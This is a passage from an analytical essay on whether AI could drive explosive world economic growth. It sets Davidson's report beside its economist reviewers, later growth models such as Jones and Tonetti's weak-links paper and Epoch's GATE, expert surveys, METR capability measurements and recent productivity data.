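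Davidson answered that poor countries also lack skilled labour, which AI could supply. Skilled people who move to poor countries usually still earn high salaries, which suggests that skill is worth a lot there even under bad government. A lack of skill plausibly explains part of the gap between rich and poor countries, but these experts earn high salaries while expertise is scarce, so their pay does not show that a country with weak courts would grow rich if expertise became abundant.

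Vollrath did not accept that the very rich show how far everyone else's consumption could rise. He estimated that Jeff Bezos had about 60,000 times Vollrath's own wealth, but certainly not 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Bezos reinvests most of his income and probably spends the rest on things deliberately made with a lot of labour, such as a suit made from yarn that villagers in Peru spin by hand.

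When Davidson pressed him, Vollrath gave a numerical example. Ninety-nine people each consume one unit of goods, which takes one unit of inputs to make. Bezos consumes 10,000 units, which take two units of inputs each. If all 100 lived like Bezos, total consumption would rise from 10,099 units to a million, but output per unit of input would fall slightly, to one half.

The example works for productivity, but GWP measures output, which rises 99-fold in the example. The supply of inputs would also have to rise about 99-fold, which is the obstacle. Davidson's theory is that AI would make labour an input that can grow this much. Vollrath also said he was open to productivity levelling off only at 100 or 1,000 times today's level, perhaps after decades or centuries. A hundredfold rise is enough for more than 17 years of growth at 30%. His concessions therefore leave more room for explosive growth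 than his answer of about 0% suggests, though he did not offer a new figure.

Vollrath conceded points to Davidson on two other uses of output, weapons and medical research. Countries that compete for military power may spend more on weapons as weapons get cheaper, and Vollrath agreed that demand would then support Davidson's argument. Davidson also asked him to imagine robots that could mine materials and build more robots without human help. People might soon have all the robot butlers they wanted but still build robots to do medical research. Vollrath agreed that they might do so indefinitely, since people always want better health. In his report, Davidson makes a similar argument about work that people want humans to do, such as that of carers and priests. Spending on this work could eventually crowd out everything else, but he thinks governments are unlikely to let their spending on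 arms and resources fall towards zero.

### How many years until people have enough?

Paul Gaggl was more favourable. He found semi-endogenous models the most plausible account of past growth and thought it was straightforward to get explosive growth by adding AI to them. He compared research to fishing in a large pond with a limited number of fish. AI might keep the catch of ideas high even while people were still needed to make the resulting goods. He did not know whether growth would reach 30%, but he wrote "why not?"

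Gaggl's doubts were about how long 30% growth could last. Bill Gates's net worth rose by about $4 billion between 2017 and 2018, and Gaggl took that as a rough upper limit on what one person could consume in a year. Starting from an average income of about $23,000, 30% annual growth would bring everyone to $4 billion in about 46 years, or about 56 if the population rose to 100 billion. At 2% growth, the same rise would take 600 to 800 years. He asked what the point of further research would be once everyone had reached that level.

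Vollrath's remarks about Bezos show that a rise in net worth is a poor measure of consumption. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact ceiling, because 30% growth closes large gaps quickly. If people had all they wanted at $10 million a year, reaching that level would still take 23 years, more than twice as long as Davidson's definition requires. Davidson suggested that better technology might let consumption keep rising without using more resources. Gaggl agreed that it might, but thought people could come to want variety instead. Innovation would then continue, but measured output per person would stop growing.

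### Output for whom?

Gaggl's calculation assumes that people own everything and that their consumption is the only reason to produce more. Korinek questioned that assumption in *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of an earlier draft. GDP counts what people consume, plus investment in things like server farms that help produce it. The energy and maintenance that keep an AI system running count as intermediate goods, which GDP leaves out. If AI systems bid up the price of energy, output for humans might even fall.

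Korinek imagined two islands that trade with each other. The humans on one sell oil to the AI systems on the other, whose technology doubles every year. In return the humans get remarkable services, but these make up only a small part of what they consume, and energy costs them more each year. Human GDP rises modestly while AI GDP almost doubles annually. Korinek said that one of his central scenarios was an AI take-off alongside relative stagnation in the human economy.

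Davidson cites this in a footnote as an intriguing possibility. He also told Jones that output could plausibly grow at 30% for longer if it included what AI systems and robots consume. But human GDP and the AI economy's output would still overlap. Korinek says that building a server farm counts towards human GDP, so an AI economy that kept adding server farms would show up in the ordinary statistics as an investment boom, at least while people owned them.

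His scenario matters for Open Philanthropy's original question because, if AI could transform the world while GWP grew slowly, reasons to expect slow GWP growth would not be reasons to expect AI to arrive late. Vollrath's answer of about 0% would then count against Cotra's definition of transformative AI, but would not be evidence that the technology is further away.

Economists can estimate some of what divides Davidson from his critics, such as how well one task substitutes for another, how quickly displaced workers find other work, and how long firms take to replace equipment. The gap between a 50% gain and a fourfold one is among these measurable differences, although estimates from today's economy may not hold once AI has changed which tasks exist. Studies of how rich people spend their money and time could test part of Vollrath's case, but only up to today's incomes. At higher incomes,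 the answer depends on how much people will value leisure, human service and products not yet invented.

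## Have later models and evidence favoured the authors or the reviewers?

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. In a discussion of the prize on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called the reviews strongly negative, meaning that anyone who agreed with them would not base decisions on the report's reasoning. Davidson replied that two reviewers gave explosive growth much lower odds than he did, but that the reviews were more positive overall. Jones, for instance, had called the report balanced and "admirably clear". Davidson had worried about missing some big consideration, but after the reviews he thought he had a good understanding of why certain experts disagreed.

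Jones praised the way the report handled the literature, which is compatible with thinking explosive growth very unlikely. A grant-maker needs the odds, so the commenter was right on that point. But the reviewers had based their low odds mostly on judgment, as Davidson had done with his higher ones. Several economists have since built models that make the assumptions explicit.

### Early models and a critic

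Ege Erdil, the ninth of Davidson's reviewers, and Tamay Besiroglu, his colleague at the research group Epoch AI, examined nine objections to explosive growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They found none decisive, though they took regulation and scarce inputs such as energy seriously. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, but it already included the chance that such AI never arrives, so they were considerably more confident than he was. Their paper is not independent support for his report, since Davidson commented on it and Open Philanthropy helped fund it.

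Erdil and Besiroglu's main advance was to work out how strong the feedback has to be for growth to accelerate. They show that if AI workers count as a kind of capital, then with a standard estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, growth would accelerate even if each doubling of capital raised output by only a little over 60%. Their second model leaves out new ideas. They estimate that hardware able to match the human brain costs about $15,000. If software could use that hardware as well as the brain uses its own, an economy that invested about 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year just by building more AI workers.

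Two other reviewers, Trammell and Korinek, surveyed the wider literature in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). They found that growth typically speeds up in models where AI does more of the production, while labour's share of income falls.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond called Davidson's report and Erdil and Besiroglu's paper "useful as thought experiments but limited methodologically". He argued that explosive growth follows trivially once a model treats AI workers as capital that an economy can accumulate without limit. He doubted that an estimate of research returns from today's economy would hold with vastly more researchers. He also argued that increasing returns in one firm need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may get better at making pizza as it grows, but people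 tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, and ideas about pizza do little to improve hamburgers. He expected AI to speed up growth for a time, perhaps dramatically, but struggled to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

Hammond is right that explosive growth in these models depends on an assumption about labour. But the 60% threshold leaves room for considerable diminishing returns, and he doesn't estimate how much further returns would fall. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a forum post by someone closer to Davidson's side, supports Hammond's point about new products. The writer worries that effective altruists, including Davidson, have relied too heavily on semi-endogenous models. Ideas may get harder to find for each existing product while entrepreneurs keep moving to new products that are easier to improve.

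### Growth held back by weak links

The most detailed case for slow acceleration comes from two Stanford economists, Jones and Tonetti (2026). This Jones is Charles Jones, whose earlier models Davidson had relied on, not the reviewer Ben Jones. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti measure how much automation contributed to American growth and then project that contribution forward.

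Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in different years. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. At a given task, machines improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people did. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. Growth came from automating tasks, and it was held back by the tasks people still did, which Jones and Tonetti call "weak links".

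Their projections depend mainly on how much faster machines improve than people:

- If the gap stays at 3.6 points a year, as in private business since 1950, growth in income per head reaches only 2.5% by 2075.
- If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points, growth reaches 9.6% in 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

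Charles Jones (2026) raised the projected growth rate for 2040 in the faster case from 9.6% to 13.0% in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk given a month after the paper. The underlying measurement is also sensitive to error. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation twofold, the lower bound on the gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The slow projection is also less of a victory for the sceptics than it looks. In the paper's central case, the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and growth eventually settles at:

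long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth and Φ measures the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas. If n is 1% and Φ is 0.95, its value for private business, long-run growth is 19% a year, though the economy would take a very long time to reach that rate. If Φ were 1 or more, growth would explode, and in the computer case Φ is about 2. So Jones and Tonetti accept Davidson's feedback loop and disagree with him largely about whether it could produce 30% growth before 2100.

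### GATE and the value of the elasticity

Another model gives far faster growth. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy that invests in chips and AI research. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, which raises output and pays for more computing power. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them.

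They then added three obstacles: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, investors doubt how far automation will go, and workers cannot switch tasks. Growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

Some of this speed comes from GATE's unrealistic assumption that AI without a body can replace people at every task. In practice, many tasks would need robots. The model's short-run predictions are also poor. It predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho thought extremely unlikely. It also implies that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Potlogea and Ho say that investors may be spending too little, or may see something the model leaves out. They conclude that nobody should be very confident either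 way.

GATE and Jones and Tonetti differ partly because they use different values for the elasticity of substitution, which Davidson and Ben Jones also disagreed about in 2021. Charles Jones uses an even lower value in later work than in his paper with Tonetti. According to the Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he calculates in his newest essay that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of all inputs. That result implies an elasticity of 0.2. The table applies each value to the same calculation, in which half of the economy becomes infinitely productive and the other half keeps its existing workers.

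| Source | Elasticity | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Jones, 2026 essay | 0.20 | 1.2 times |
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.30 | 1.3 times |
| Ben Jones, 2021 review (implied) | 0.37 | 1.5 times |
| GATE | 0.61 | 2.9 times |
| Davidson, 2021 reply | 0.67 | 4 times |

These are one-off gains, so the growth rate also depends on how long they take to arrive. With GATE's elasticity, making 30% of tasks infinitely productive would multiply output by about two and a half if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. That is 20% growth a year if spread over five years, but less than 2% a year if spread over 50.

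*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Charles Jones by the blogger Bayesian Investor, is mainly about timing. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because robots that can do general work as well as a typical person should arrive around 2030. Jones's slower case implies the 2040s or later. The blogger argues that if no essential task needs a person, the elasticity stops mattering and the remaining limits are things like energy. This follows from Jones's model, in which growth explodes once machines can do everything. But the date depends on AI's progress at cognitive tasks carrying over to physical ones. The post supports that with some demonstrations of robot dexterity, which fall far short of work such as rewiring an old house.

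### How much research must AI take over?

Ben Jones has since worked out his objection in more detail. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he asks what AI would have to do to make a field of research progress ten times faster, a target he bases partly on Davidson's report. His answer depends on how many research tasks AI can do, how well it does them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. For the last factor he uses an elasticity of 0.5, citing his earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields.

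If AI became infinitely good at every task it did, the largest possible speed-up would be:

maximum speed-up = 1 / (⅔ × h)²

Here h is the share of today's human research tasks that people would still do, and the two-thirds is labour's current share of research spending. If AI took over a quarter of those tasks, progress could be at most four times faster. At half, the limit is nine times, and at 90% it is 225 times. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half. The productivity gain AI needs for that speed-up shrinks as its share of tasks grows, from about 100-fold at 60% to about tenfold at 80%.

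This is more favourable to Davidson than Jones's review was, because it doesn't require full automation. But it concerns research, which is only about 3% of the economy, and the first burst of progress would probably fade as ideas got harder to find. Jones expects pure mathematics and software to gain far more than drug development or particle physics, where much of the work is experimental.

Jones remained doubtful about a radical transformation in an April 2026 talk (San Francisco Fed, *Benjamin F. Jones*, 2026). He again used the examples of the combine harvester and the computer, and summed up his case as "Bottlenecks kill infinities". He was more hopeful about services such as medical diagnosis and legal work, which make up a large part of the economy and which earlier machines did little to improve. He thought AI might make them much cheaper.

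Davidson's newer work starts with feedback loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another, while higher output funds more research in all of them. Korinek, who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report, is a co-author. In the model, growth explodes if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as AI took over further tasks quickly enough.

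Davidson's argument could fail on that last condition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines AI research itself and finds that if the share of tasks only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks make up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually limit its speed. It adds that if the supply of computing power is fixed, more capable AI only spreads that power over more tasks. Research then keeps speeding up only if AI also needs less computing power to run, which has the same effect as a growing number of researchers.

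Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the chance that each loop alone could sustain accelerating AI progress: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. These are judgments about AI progress, and the effect on GWP would also depend on all the bottlenecks that Ben Jones describes.

The two sides are now close to agreeing on what to measure. Jones calculates the effect of a given level of automation, while Davidson and his colleagues ask what happens if that level keeps rising. We would learn more from a study of how quickly the research tasks people still do are being automated than from another estimate of long-run growth.

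### What economists now expect

Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus did not ask about AI in the 2018 survey that Davidson relied on. The mean forecast was that world income per head would grow by 2.1% a year until 2100.

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts about AI and economic growth between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 401 ordinary Americans and 159 specialists: 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or on policy, and 38 forecasters with strong records. The abstract gives a median forecast of 2.5% annual growth in American GDP in every group, including employees of AI companies. Standard forecasts were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The median respondent also expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, so ignorance of AI does not explain the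 low growth forecast.

The organisers also asked about a scenario in which AI outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) reports that growth could then reach levels not seen since the Second World War. American growth peaked at about 19% in 1942, so even matching the wartime record would fall well short of 30%.

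We cannot tell from the two surveys how much opinion has changed, because the older one covers world income per head over most of a century and the newer one covers total American output over a few years. The newer survey shows that experts who take AI seriously still expect fairly ordinary growth in the near term. But it provides little evidence about 2100, which was Davidson's question, and even in its fast scenario, AI cannot do every task.

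### AI abilities and output since 2021

In 2021, Ben Jones was doubtful partly because machine learning seemed far from general cognitive work. Measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, have since made that view hard to maintain. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

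So far, the wider economy shows no such acceleration. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, near the low end of its range over the past two years. Even in programming, where AI is strong, much of the extra activity does not reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

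The programming result resembles the bottlenecks Ben Jones described. Writing code has become far faster, but someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and get people to use it. The result is evidence that partial automation can have a modest effect on output, but it doesn't show whether the effect would stay modest if AI did those other tasks as well.

Slow productivity growth counts against the fastest forecasts. Jones and Tonetti's computer case starts with growth of 4.2% a year in 2020, about twice the usual American rate, and GATE's 23% for 2027 looks even less likely than it did. Slow productivity growth is weak evidence against Davidson, who did not expect explosive growth before AI could do almost any remote job. We also can't use the sceptics' models to forecast the effects of full automation from today's figures. In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, growth over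 the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually do everything or 3% of tasks always need people.

METR's results leave the question open for a different reason. Its tasks are mostly software work and don't include nursing, construction or running a laboratory. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, and a model that completes such a task half the time may still need a person to find the failures. Longer time horizons make it more likely that AI will take over most cognitive work this century, but they don't show how much output would rise if it did, because that depends on the tasks METR does not test.
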